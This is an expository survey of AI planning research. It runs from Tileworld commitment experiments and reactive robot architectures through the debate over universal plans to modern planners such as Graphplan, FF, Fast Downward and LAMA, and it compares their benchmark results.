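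The time an agent spends planning can determine whether it reaches a hole before the hole disappears. Suppose a hole is eight moves away, each move takes one tick of the clock and making a plan takes two. A bold agent, which plans only once, arrives after 2 + 8 = 10 ticks. A cautious agent, which plans again before every move, needs 8 × 3 = 24. If the hole lasts 15 ticks, only the bold agent fills it. But if making a plan takes a tenth of a tick, the agents need 8.1 and 8.8 ticks, so the extra planning adds only 0.7 ticks. If the hole vanishes after the second move, the cautious agent turns to another one at once, while the bold agent still makes the remaining six moves.

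Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment made agents more effective. Pollack's team confirmed this in a larger experiment in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. Agents in the original Tileworld had little to think about because their only kind of goal was filling holes, and how they filled a hole didn't affect its value. Pollack's team added fuel that the agent had to replenish, stockpiles for it to build, and tiles of different shapes that earned more points in matching holes.

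The experiment combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered its options before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed. Each combination had 51 trials of 80,000 ticks, for a total of 7,854 trials. Pollack measured effectiveness by the agent's normalised score.

More committed agents tended to do better, and by how much depended on how fast the world changed. The table compares the most and least committed agents at six of the rates of change. The t statistic is the difference between their average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference. With this many trials, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

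| Rate of change | t statistic |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

In the slowest worlds there was usually time to consider every option, so the filter helped little. As the world changed faster, new options appeared more often and time spent considering them did more harm, which favoured the committed agent. Faster change also meant that the agent could complete only a small share of its tasks, so each missed opportunity mattered more. Beyond a rate of about 20, this second effect reduced the committed agent's advantage. At the fastest rate both agents failed at nearly everything, so their results hardly differed.

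The advantage was never large, at most about 0.11 on the normalised scale, and it levelled off, so that beyond a certain point changing the level of commitment made no further difference. The Tileworld is artificial by design, and the rates at which commitment helps will differ in other environments. The experiments nevertheless contradict the idea that a planner is useless whenever time is short. Agents that planned did well or badly depending on how fast the world changed and how they rationed their thinking. Pollack and Ringuette noted that other researchers hoped to avoid such rationing by building the decisions into the agent in advance, and considered it an open question whether that would work in complex domains.

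## Agents that do little or no planning while they act

From about 1985, several groups built agents whose designers had made most decisions in advance. In the standard robot design until then, one program turned sensor readings into a model of the world, a planner used the model to make a plan, and a third program carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two ways this design failed. The world could change while the planner was working, and after one step went wrong, the robot would carry out the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the situation. One result was that somebody had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop button, which Gat calls "running researcher syndrome".

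### Robots built in layers

Rodney Brooks of MIT introduced the subsumption architecture in 1986. It divides a robot's controller into layers, each of which links sensors to motors. In Brooks's first design, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things by treating each object its sonar detected as a force pushing it away. A second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds, and a third steered it towards distant places. Each layer is a network of finite-state machines, which switch between a few states when signals arrive. A higher layer takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one.

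The designer decides in advance which signals override which. The robot computes only its next signals while it moves, without a plan or a symbolic model to search. Brooks later used such robots to argue against the physical symbol system hypothesis.

Gat recalls these robots racing around the laboratory while robots with planners were still planning. The most ambitious one, Herbert, looked for soda cans in offices and picked them up. According to Gat, no record exists of Herbert completing the whole task without a fault, and no later subsumption robot matched its abilities. One likely reason is that higher layers interfere with the internals of lower ones, so a small change to a lower layer can force a redesign of the whole controller.

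Tooth, a small robot from 1989, was far more reliable at an easier task. It found foam coffee cups and carried them to a lamp, using two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. Its higher layers sent advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. Tooth and Rocky III, an outdoor robot with the same kind of controller, ran many dozens of trials without failing. But neither could do a different task without being reprogrammed, and these trials did not compare them with a planning robot on the same task.

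### Pengi

*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presented a program that plays a video game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. A bee can kill the penguin by reaching it, and either can kill the other by kicking a block into it.

Pengi has a simulated visual system and a central system. The visual system puts markers on the few objects that matter at the moment and reports facts about them, such as which of two is closer. The central system, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates with no memory, turns those facts into a move. In Marick's podcast *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, Chapman describes a case where the penguin, a block and a bee are in line. If the penguin is closer to the block than the bee is, the network sends the penguin to kick the block. If the bee is closer, the network moves the penguin out of the way.

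The markers keep the network small. A marker stands for "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick", whichever bee or block that is. On a board with 100 blocks and five bees, a program with a separate name for each object would need 500 versions of the rule about kicking, but Pengi needs only one.

Pengi can also do things that look planned. It may kick a block so that the block stops in line with a bee, then follow the block and kick it again. The program doesn't store this sequence. Each arrangement of objects triggers one move, and if the bee wanders off, the arrangement changes and a different rule applies.

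Chapman told Marick that Pengi could track more moving objects than a person can, but played much worse than a reasonably competent human. He and Agre gave it only a small set of routines before abandoning it. Pengi therefore showed that purposeful behaviour doesn't always require a plan, but not that an agent could play well without one.

### Compiling a specification into a circuit

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling still used logic, but only at the design stage. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) argued that a robot in an unpredictable environment has to respond to changes and check that its actions have their intended effects. Executing a program blindly is good enough only for simple tasks in carefully prepared surroundings.

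Wooldridge and Jennings describe the two programs that the method uses. The first, RULER, builds the circuit for perception. The designer states what each input signal means, which facts always hold, how the world changes and what an output signal should mean. For example, the designer might state that signal 1 is on when the bumper touches something, that the way ahead is then blocked, and that it stays blocked until the robot turns. RULER can then produce a circuit with an output that is on when the way is blocked. The second program, GAPPS, takes a goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and produces a circuit that selects actions.

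All the symbolic reasoning ends before the robot starts to move. If no signal passes through more than 50 gates, and each gate takes 10 nanoseconds, the robot has its next action within half a microsecond. This limit is proven without experiment, but it covers only response time. The outputs have the right meaning only if the designer's statements about the world are true. Wooldridge and Jennings noted in 1995 that the theoretical limits of the method were not well understood.

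### Universal plans

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, had a planner generate the reactions automatically. Schoppers's planner received only a goal and the operators, with no initial state, and worked out what to do in every situation it anticipated. If the goal is to have block A on block B, a universal plan could consist of four rules, which the robot checks in order before each move:

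1. If A is on B, stop.
2. If there is a block on A, move the top block of A's tower to the table.
3. If there is a block on B, move the top block of B's tower to the table.
4. Otherwise, move A onto B.

Schoppers imagined a baby who wanders around knocking blocks over. If the baby takes block A off block B, the robot looks again, finds which of its four rules now applies and continues without making a new plan. The same rules also work with ten blocks, in any of their millions of arrangements.

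### Ginsberg's objection

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function that assigns an action to every possible situation, and objected that most such plans are far too large to store. Looking up an action may be fast, but that speed requires a lot of memory.

The proof compares the number of possible universal plans with the number of small circuits. Suppose a robot has n on/off sensors, any combination of readings can occur, and the readings are enough to determine the right action. Three sensors give eight situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act in each situation, there are 2⁸ = 256 universal plans. With n sensors there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

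A circuit can be much smaller than a table that lists every situation, so Ginsberg counted circuits too. A gate with two inputs can be one of 16 types. In a circuit with g gates, each gate input can come from any of the g gates or n sensors, and so can the final output, so there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits of that size.

With 20 sensors there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ universal plans, but at most about 2³⁰⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits with 10,000 gates, so nearly all the plans need a larger circuit. The table shows roughly how many gates are needed before there are as many circuits as plans.

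| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 15 billion |

Every ten extra sensors multiply the number of gates by at least 500. Accepting slightly inaccurate actions, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, does not reduce the numbers in the table, because they are already for a robot that only decides whether to act.

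The four rules for A and B form a small universal plan, but Ginsberg doubted that small plans were typical. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person might carry both blocks at once, put the second block down first or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on many facts, including whose baby it is. Ginsberg's other example was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations.

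Nils Nilsson, one of the creators of STRIPS, had suggested that "plan" could be one of the actions in the table. Ginsberg agreed that this would work, but the table would then store only plans the agent already had, and a planner would still need to handle everything else. Ginsberg also accepted that approximate universal plans were suitable for walking or playing a video game, and that an agent could prepare for all reasonably likely situations.

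### The replies

Chapman answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions. By the same reasoning, vision would need a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a designer can exploit, and an agent with some memory, such as the markers in Pengi's visual system, can work with a much smaller circuit.

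The counting argument also applies to planners. There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of a million bits, so no planner of that size could produce the right actions for most of the 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ universal plans for 20 sensors, however long it ran. Ginsberg saw this difficulty and relied on the intuition that people solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", which a program might imitate. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to prefer planners to circuits unless the structure of real tasks helps planners more.

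Chapman also wrote a program called Blockhead, in one day, to solve the fruitcake problem. Given a stack of labelled blocks, Blockhead builds a copy:

1. It marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same label.
3. It moves anything on top of that block to the table.
4. It puts the block on the new stack, moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process until it reaches the top.

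Chapman showed Blockhead working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ configurations. Its central system has only 152 gates, so a huge number of situations does not always require a huge circuit. But the 152 gates do not include the visual system, which finds a block with a given label on request and reads the simulation's data directly. Ginsberg had already objected to a similar solution by Nilsson because it relied on sensors designed for the problem. Copying a stack is also easy for a planner that doesn't need the shortest plan, so Blockhead's success is not evidence about problems that are hard for every known method.

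Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, accepted that universal plans save time by using more space and defended that trade. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, later challenged the assumption that sensor readings are independent, since, for example, block A can't be on block B while B is on A. In a blocks world with N blocks, the number of states grows roughly as Nᴺ, but Schoppers's universal plans grew only as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 multiplies Nᴺ by about 10¹⁶ but N³ by only eight. The plans stay small because their rules contain variables. The rule about "the top block of A's tower", for example, applies to whichever block is on top.

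Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, replaced the counting argument with a proof about planning problems. They considered universal plans that reach the goal whenever it can be reached. One such plan is a table of exponential size that a program can read in polynomial time. Another is a small planner that finds a shortest plan before every step and outputs only the first action. If the plans weren't the shortest, the agent might switch back and forth between two of them forever. Jonsson and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption, no method keeps both the size and the running time polynomial for all problems.

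Their proof uses 3-SAT, in which n variables allow at most 8n³ different clauses. The goal is to mark every possible clause as satisfied, and clauses not in the formula start out marked. All formulas with n variables share the same actions and goal and differ only in the initial state, so a single universal plan would cover them all. With 20 variables, no solution needs more than 64,040 steps. If the universal plan were small and fast, an agent could test any 20-variable formula by following the plan for that many steps.

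This would make the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapse to one of its lower levels. Most theorists expect no such collapse, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Preparing reactions in advance therefore does not avoid the worst case. But like the theorems about planners, the result applies to methods that must work on every problem.

### Stored plans chosen at run time

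Other designers let the agent reason while it acts but gave it ready-made plans to choose from. In *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains*, Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers (1987) used the Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS, to control a mobile robot. PRS keeps explicit records of the robot's beliefs, goals and intentions. Its library contains partly worked-out plans, each with a condition for when to consider it. A new goal or observation can activate a plan, and the active plans are the robot's current intentions.

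The steps of a stored plan can be goals with stored plans of their own. If a delivery has five steps and the library contains four methods for each, 21 entries (one for the delivery and 20 for its steps) represent 4⁵ = 1,024 ways of making the delivery. The robot can wait to choose how to get upstairs until it reaches the lift and can see whether it is working. However, choosing one step at a time saves computation only because the robot does not examine all the combinations, so an early choice may make a later step impossible.

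Wooldridge and Jennings report that researchers tested PRS on simulated maintenance procedures for the space shuttle. IRMA, which Michael Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed in 1988, also has a plan library and records of beliefs, desires and intentions. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, it also has a means-ends reasoner, which looks for ways to carry out the agent's intentions, and a component that watches for new opportunities. The options then pass through the filter later tested in Tileworld, and a deliberation process chooses among those that remain. IRMA still reasons about what to do, but its existing plans limit how much it has to consider.

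### Robots with three layers

By the early 1990s, at least three groups had independently arrived at a design that combined planning with fast reactions. In Gat's terms, it has three parts that run at the same time:

- The **controller** runs simple feedback loops, such as following a wall. It keeps almost no memory and responds within a fixed time.
- The **sequencer** chooses which loop to run. It remembers what has happened so far but does no searching.
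- The **deliberator** does the slow computation, such as planning, while the other two keep the robot moving.

Whether a computation is slow depends on how quickly the surroundings change. Gat assigns both planning and some polynomial-time vision algorithms to the deliberator, because either may finish late. In surroundings that change slowly enough, even the controller could contain a planner. The design therefore separates computations by their actual speed rather than their complexity class.

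Chapman rejected such hybrids in 1989. He thought planning required so much computation, and reactive systems were so short-sighted, that they would be useless even in combination. Gat's account of a robot called Alfred is evidence against this. At a 1993 contest, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had a map but not its starting position, so it followed walls and recorded its turns until the deliberator found only one place on the map that matched them. The deliberator then planned Alfred's routes by exhaustive search.

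Alfred was the only robot to complete the task, although somebody had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot because it had no sensor for that. One person wrote all the code for the contest in three days. Exhaustive search was fast enough because the maze was small, and the other two layers dealt with obstacles and unreliable sensors.

### Why researchers turned away from planning

Chapman is the clearest example of a researcher whom the theorems influenced. In his reply to Ginsberg, he wrote that he had used similar complexity arguments against classical planning. But in a 1986 conference paper, republished on Chapman's website, Meaningness, he and Agre named seven problems that had led researchers to the new view. Intractability was one, and others included programming mobile robots, describing how people use machines and explaining how children's minds develop.

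Philosophy mattered at least as much to Agre and Chapman. In his notes on the paper, Chapman describes a draft of Hubert Dreyfus's commentary on Martin Heidegger as the biggest single influence on their work. They took from Heidegger the idea that people handle most everyday activity without deliberation and start to plan only when something goes wrong. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) also describes bringing philosophy, literary theory and anthropology into technical work. Chapman gave Marick a further argument that doesn't depend on any theorem about planning. He said that people often react within a fraction of a second, which is too little time for a slow brain to prove that an action is right.

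These influences cannot be separated by date. Agre wrote two papers on everyday routines in February and May 1985, before Chapman's report on planning appeared in November. But Chapman had submitted the thesis the report was based on in January, and he thanked Agre for comments on it.

Roboticists gave more practical reasons. According to Gat's history, planning and modelling the world had proved very hard, and robots got into trouble when they followed plans without checking the results. Kaelbling and Schoppers both started from the unpredictability of the environment. A faster planner would have reduced the difficulty of planning, but a robot would still have had to watch for unexpected changes. These accounts come from only a few people, some writing long afterwards, but they suggest that Wooldridge and Jennings gave the theorems too much weight. Bylander and Erol's group did not publish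 their main results until the 1990s, when Brooks's robots, Pengi, universal plans and PRS already existed.

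## Why later planners solve large problems in minutes

In 1995, the year of Wooldridge and Jennings's survey, Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst presented a planner called Graphplan. It took about a second to solve a problem on which two well-known planners, UCPOP and Prodigy, had found no plan after ten minutes. Over the next decade, other researchers made planners even faster. Deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete, and the new planners still took exponential time on some problems. They were faster on many others because they exploited structure in those problems that the hardest ones lack.

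### Graphplan's layered graph

Graphplan does some quick reasoning about time before it searches. *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis* (Blum and Furst, 1997) illustrates this with a rocket that has fuel for one flight. The rocket and two pieces of cargo, A and B, start in London, and the goal is to have both pieces in Paris. Graphplan builds a graph with alternating layers of facts and actions. Each layer of facts contains everything that might be true by then, including all the facts from earlier layers.

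| Layer | What is new in it |
|---|---|
| Facts at time 1 | A, B and the rocket are in London; the rocket has fuel |
| Actions at time 1 | Load A; load B; fly to Paris |
| Facts at time 2 | A is in the rocket; B is in the rocket; the rocket is in Paris |
| Actions at time 2 | Unload A or B in London |
| Facts at time 3 | None |
| Actions at time 3 | Unload A in Paris; unload B in Paris |
| Facts at time 4 | A is in Paris; B is in Paris |

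Unloading A in Paris requires A to be in the rocket and the rocket to be in Paris. Both facts appear at time 2, but they cannot both be true then. Loading A requires the rocket to be in London, and flying takes it away, so Graphplan marks the two actions as mutually exclusive. It also marks two facts as exclusive if every way of producing one excludes every way of producing the other. By time 3 the rocket can have loaded A and then flown to Paris, so the exclusion disappears and the unloading actions enter the graph.

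Once all the goals appear in a layer with no exclusions between them, Graphplan searches backward. If the goals are at time 4, for example, it picks actions at time 3 that achieve them and don't exclude one another, then treats the preconditions of those actions as the goals for time 3, and so on back to the start. If it can't achieve a set of goals at a given time, it records this and never tries that set at that time again. If the whole search fails, it adds another layer.

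The graph stays small because it lists facts rather than states. With two rockets, three cities and ten pieces of cargo, it has 446 nodes. The cargo alone has 5¹⁰, or about ten million, possible arrangements, because each piece can be in any of the cities or rockets. Blum and Furst proved that building the graph takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of layers, if the number of variables in an operator has a fixed limit. The backward search can still take exponential time.

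The table compares Graphplan's times with those of partial-order planners on standard test problems.

| Problem | Graphplan | Partial-order planners |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a flat tyre (19 actions) | 1.1 to 1.3 seconds | No plan in 10 minutes with the goals in their standard order |
| Monkey and bananas (three problems) | 0.7, 2.8 and 3.4 seconds | About 90 seconds on average for most methods |
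| Repairing a fridge (two problems) | 4.0 and 11.3 seconds | 30 to 300 seconds |

Blum and Furst warned that exact times were not comparable, because Graphplan was written in C and UCPOP and Prodigy in Lisp. However, they ran Graphplan on a slower machine. UCPOP and Prodigy could also solve the tyre problem much faster if the goals were given in a more favourable order. Graphplan was much less sensitive to goal order.

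The exclusions cover only pairs. If the goals are to have A on B, B on C and C on A, any two are possible together, so the graph doesn't show that all three together are impossible. Graphplan was also slow at finding a route through many places when every place was linked to every other, because the exclusions between pairs soon disappeared. Finding all the exclusions that hold can be as hard as planning.

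### Planning as satisfiability

Henry Kautz and Bart Selman returned to Green's idea of planning by general-purpose logical reasoning, but replaced first-order logic with propositional logic. They proposed the method in 1992, and by 1996 it was solving problems that Graphplan could not solve. In *Pushing the Envelope*, Kautz and Selman (1996) argue that researchers were wrong to conclude from the poor scaling of first-order theorem proving in the 1970s that planning needed its own algorithms.

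The method fixes the length of the plan in advance and creates a variable for every fact and every action at each time step, such as "A is on B at time 3". The formula states the initial situation, the goal, what each action requires and changes, and that nothing else changes. Any assignment that makes the formula true describes a plan. If no such assignment exists, there is no plan of that length.

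To find the shortest plan, the program tries several lengths. If the shortest plan has seven steps, the program might fail at 2 and 4, find a plan at 8, then fail at 6 and succeed at 7. A polynomial limit on plan length puts the problem in NP, and programs for NP-complete problems were improving quickly.

One of these was Walksat, which starts with random truth values for the variables. It picks a false clause and changes the value of one of its variables, usually the one whose change makes the fewest other clauses false. Sometimes it picks a variable from the clause at random to avoid getting stuck. It repeats this until every clause is true or it reaches a limit.

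| Problem | Actions in plan | Graphplan | Walksat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | 34 | 520 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Parcel delivery | 65 | No plan in 10 hours | 1.9 seconds |
| Blocks world | 18 | 7.5 hours | 22 seconds |
| Blocks world with 19 blocks | 36 | Too large for memory | 937 seconds |

Nineteen blocks have about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, yet Walksat found a shortest plan, with 36 actions, in under 16 minutes. The simple method of putting blocks on the table and rebuilding the towers would have taken 58 actions.

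Kautz and Selman wrote the formulas behind these times by hand, using their own understanding of each domain. When they translated Graphplan's graphs automatically, Walksat needed 4.7 seconds for the rocket problem, and the formulas for the larger blocks problems did not fit in memory. Walksat also cannot prove that no plan exists. Kautz and Selman used a separate, systematic program to show that the 19-block problem had no plan shorter than 36 steps, but that program could not find the 36-step plan.

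### Estimates that ignore deleted facts

A third approach went back to searching through states, guided by a better estimate of the distance to the goal. HSP, a planner by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, derived this estimate automatically from the operators by ignoring the facts that actions delete. In the resulting relaxed problem, a block that moves from A to B is then in both places, and B stays clear after the block lands on it.

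Bylander had proved that finding some plan is easy when operators delete nothing and never require a fact to be false. The estimate uses this easy case as a guide to the hard one. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still NP-hard, so planners use an approximation that they can compute in polynomial time, as Hoffmann (2005) explains in *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*.

HSP estimates how many actions it takes to make each fact true. The estimate is 0 for facts that are already true. For any other fact, HSP looks at the actions that add it, finds the one whose preconditions have the lowest total estimate, and adds one to that total. The estimate for the state is the sum of the estimates for the goals.

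In the Sussman anomaly, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goals are to have A on B and B on C. The calculation goes as follows:

1. B and C are clear, so putting B on C needs only facts that cost 0. The fact that B is on C therefore costs 1.
2. Taking C off A also needs only facts that cost 0. The fact that A is clear therefore costs 1.
3. Putting A on B requires A to be clear, at a cost of 1, and B to be clear, at a cost of 0. The fact that A is on B therefore costs 2.
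4. The two goals cost 1 + 2 = 3, which is the length of the shortest real plan.

FF, by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, uses the same relaxation but builds a relaxed plan and counts its actions. To find that plan, it runs Graphplan on the problem with deletions removed. Without deletions, no facts or actions exclude each other, so the backward search never has to undo a choice. Hoffmann and Nebel prove in *The FF Planning System* (2001) that this takes polynomial time.

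The next table gives both estimates for the initial state and the three states one move away from it. Each state is written as towers, with each tower read from top to bottom.

| State | HSP's estimate | FF's estimate | Real distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA + B (initial state) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A + B + C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CB + A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| BCA | 3 | 3 | 4 |

When C is on B, both goals require B to be clear. HSP counts the removal of C twice, once for each goal, while FF counts it once. In the tower BCA, both estimates are too low because B has to come off C and later go back, but in the relaxed problem B still counts as being on C after it has moved away.

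Despite these errors, a planner that always moves to the state with the lowest estimate solves the problem that planners working on one goal at a time had failed on. It puts C on the table, then B on C (which lowers the estimate to 1), then A on B, without making a wrong move.

In outline, FF looks one action ahead from its current state, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It moves there and does not go back. It considers only "helpful" actions, which are those that produce something the relaxed plan needs after its first step. On one task in a machine-shop domain, the 637 states FF examined had 523,030 successors, of which only 7,663 came from helpful actions. If the search gets stuck, FF starts again with a slower method that considers every action.

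At the planning competition in 2000, each program had half an hour per task on a 500 MHz computer. FF outperformed all the other fully automatic planners. It solved one 50-block task in 1.27 seconds, while a rival, System R, took 892 seconds. But FF solved only about two thirds of the large blocks-world tasks, and System R solved them all. FF sometimes built towers that it later had to take apart, and its search got stuck.

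### Fast Downward

Malte Helmert's Fast Downward won the main track for non-optimal planning in 2004. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert 2006) begins with a task in which three cars and a truck deliver two parcels. In STRIPS the task has 35 true-or-false facts, such as "parcel 1 is at C", which give 34 billion combinations. Nearly all of them are impossible because they put a parcel in several places or in none. Fast Downward translates the facts into six variables, one for the position of each parcel and vehicle, and these have only 11,616 combinations.

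The translation also shows which parts of the task depend on others. A parcel can move only if a vehicle is in the right place, but a vehicle can move regardless of where the parcels are. The planner can therefore estimate how many actions it takes to move a parcel by finding the parcel's route first and then adding the trips that the vehicles must make. Helmert called this the causal graph heuristic. It does not ignore deletions, but when variables depend on one another in a circle, it ignores some preconditions to break the circle.

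Even the small subproblems behind this estimate are NP-complete. Helmert used a fast method that can fail to solve them and reported that it had never failed in practice.

One version of Fast Downward combines the causal graph heuristic with FF's estimate. It keeps a separate queue of states for each and alternates between the queues, so that when one estimate stops distinguishing good states from bad ones, the other may still help. Helmert gave the planner 300 seconds per task, and this version solved all but 22 of the 510 tasks in 14 sets from the first three competitions. It failed on 8 of the 22 warehouse tasks, while a planner called LPG solved them all. But LPG failed on 55 of 60 tasks based on the card game Freecell, and this version of Fast Downward failed on only 12.

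### Why the benchmarks are easier than the worst case

Each competition task comes from a domain with a fixed set of operators and many possible starting positions and goals. Helmert worked out the complexity of the 2002 and 2004 competition domains in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (2006).

| Domain | Finding some plan | Finding a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring power in a damaged network; two tasks about finding deadlocks in software | Polynomial | Polynomial |
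| Warehouses, driver routes, planetary rovers, satellites, air travel | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Freecell | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Oil pipelines | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Airport ground traffic | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In the five domains of the second row, a planner can find a plan by achieving one goal after another. A parcel that has reached its destination can stay there while the trucks deliver the rest. The planner has to work out which trips to combine, as in the shopping example, only if it must find a shortest plan.

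A domain that has a polynomial-time method can still be hard for a general planner, which has to discover the method. Helmert found that a simple greedy procedure is enough to restore power, yet the tasks were very challenging for the leading planners of the time. By contrast, the proof for airports builds layouts in which aircraft block one another like the pieces of a sliding puzzle, and some of these layouts need exponentially many moves. Some of the competition's airport tasks used real data from Munich, but the proof does not imply that Munich's taxiways have such a layout.

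Hoffmann analysed 30 domains to find out why ignoring deletions works so well. In 12 of them, FF's search would always take polynomial time if it used the exact length of the shortest relaxed plan, because a better state is never more than a fixed number of moves away. FF only approximates that length, so the result helps explain its success but does not guarantee it.

Hoffmann and Nebel admitted that they had designed FF by trying it on eight of the standard domains, which biased it towards those domains. Its results on domains introduced later suggest that it did not merely suit its test problems. In *Planner Museum*, a comparison of old and new planners by Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026), FF solved 119 tasks on domains from the 2008 competition, one more than LAMA, a leading entrant that year. The organisers of the numeric tracks at the 2026 International Planning Competition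 kept the domains secret until the evaluation to prevent tuning.

*A Probabilistic Analysis of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1996) examines how the difficulty of planning depends on the number of operators when their preconditions and effects are chosen at random. A simple algorithm can quickly prove that most problems with few operators have no plan, and another soon finds a plan when there are many operators, because many plans exist. The thresholds for "few" and "many" both grow in proportion to n × ln g, where n is the number of facts and g is the number of goals. But the gap between these thresholds widens exponentially with the number of preconditions and effects, and Bylander's simple algorithms do not settle the problems that fall inside it.

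Jussi Rintanen studied that middle region in *Phase Transitions in Classical Planning* (2004). On hard random problems there, a satisfiability-based planner outperformed two heuristic-search planners, the reverse of the usual result in competitions. Random problems lack the regularity of parcel-delivery problems, so an estimate that ignores deletions is less informative.

### Planners with real deadlines

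In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Remote Agent's planner received goals such as running the ion engine and photographing asteroids for navigation, and produced a timed schedule for a second program, the executive, to carry out. Planning took hours on the spacecraft's slow processor. The designers therefore made planning one of the scheduled activities, so the planner prepared the next plan while the executive carried out the current one. If a plan failed, the executive could put the spacecraft into a safe standby state until a new plan was ready.

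A timing error in the executive interrupted the first run, and the team completed the experiment later that week. The flight shows that a slow planner can still meet its deadlines if its designers know how long it takes and the agent has something safe to do while it waits for a plan. The engineers had given the planner search rules written for this mission, so the flight is not evidence that a general planner would have been fast enough.

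The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*, a 2005 shooting game, had to respond while a player was firing at them. Jeff Orkin, who designed their planner, based it on STRIPS and gave each action a numerical weight, so that a standard search algorithm could find the plan with the lowest total weight. In one of Orkin's examples, a soldier tries to open a door that the player is holding shut. The soldier makes a new plan to kick the door in, and if that also fails, dives through a window. The plans had only a few actions and the soldiers considered only a few facts, so the search stayed small despite exponential growth. Agre and Chapman had used a video game to show how well an agent could manage without planning, but *F.E.A.R.* showed that by 2005 a game could run a planner for each opponent.

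Planning competitions test the same ability on much larger problems. In the Agile Track, planners have five minutes per task and score more the sooner they find any plan, so the score measures the speed an agent with a deadline needs. Every entrant fails on some tasks.

### Recent planners and the problems that defeat them

Faster computers do not account for most of the improvement. Lequen and colleagues ran 29 planners dating from 1998 to 2023 on the same modern machines, with 30 minutes per task. They used 42 domains with 30 tasks each, and scaled the tasks to challenge current planners. The table lists some of the planners that set new records.

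| Planner | Competition | Tasks solved out of 1,260 |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBox2 | 1998 | 42 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA (revised) | 2011 | 781 |
| Mercury | 2014 | 819 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

BlackBox2 translated Graphplan's graph into a satisfiability problem. In 1999 Kautz and Selman predicted that satisfiability programs would improve so fast that separate research on planning methods would become unnecessary. That prediction has not come true for planners that may return any valid plan. Madagascar, a satisfiability planner from 2014, solved 380 tasks, fewer than half of Mercury's total.

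LAMA combines FF's estimate with a count of landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the Sussman anomaly, for example, every plan must clear A. LAMA still outperformed every planner that competed in the 2023 Agile Track. It remains a standard baseline for new planners, as in *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026), and for language models that write plans, as in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

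Newer planners mostly add to these ideas. Scorpion Maidu, which makes up half of Levitron, takes states in turn from several queues. Some queues rank states by FF's estimate, some by landmarks, and one favours states that contain a combination of facts the search has not seen before. That last queue helps when the estimates are misleading. Nebula, the planner in *Bilevel MCTS for Amortized O(1) Node Selection in Classical Planning* (2025), solved an average of 145 of the 200 tasks from the 2018 competition, compared with 123 for LAMA.

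No planner is best in every domain. In the same tests, LAMA solved one of 20 tasks in the labyrinth domain and Nebula about four, while two planners that rely on novelty solved 15. Those two solved none of the tasks based on Nurikabe, a logic puzzle, where every other planner solved at least eight. In one of the domains that Lequen and colleagues used, System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks, while almost no other planner solved more than 20.

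Estimates that ignore deletions are known to work poorly on problems with limited resources, because in the relaxed problem a truck never runs out of fuel. The estimate therefore doesn't reflect the risk of running out, and the planner may drive the truck somewhere from which it cannot return. In a delivery domain with scarce fuel, FF failed on four tasks that an older planner, Unpop, had solved.

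A planner can fail on a very large task before it starts to search, because most planners first replace each operator with a separate action for every combination of objects. In a task with 100 objects, an operator with five variables can produce up to ten billion actions. Powerlifted, the other of Levitron's two planners, saves memory by working with the operators as written.

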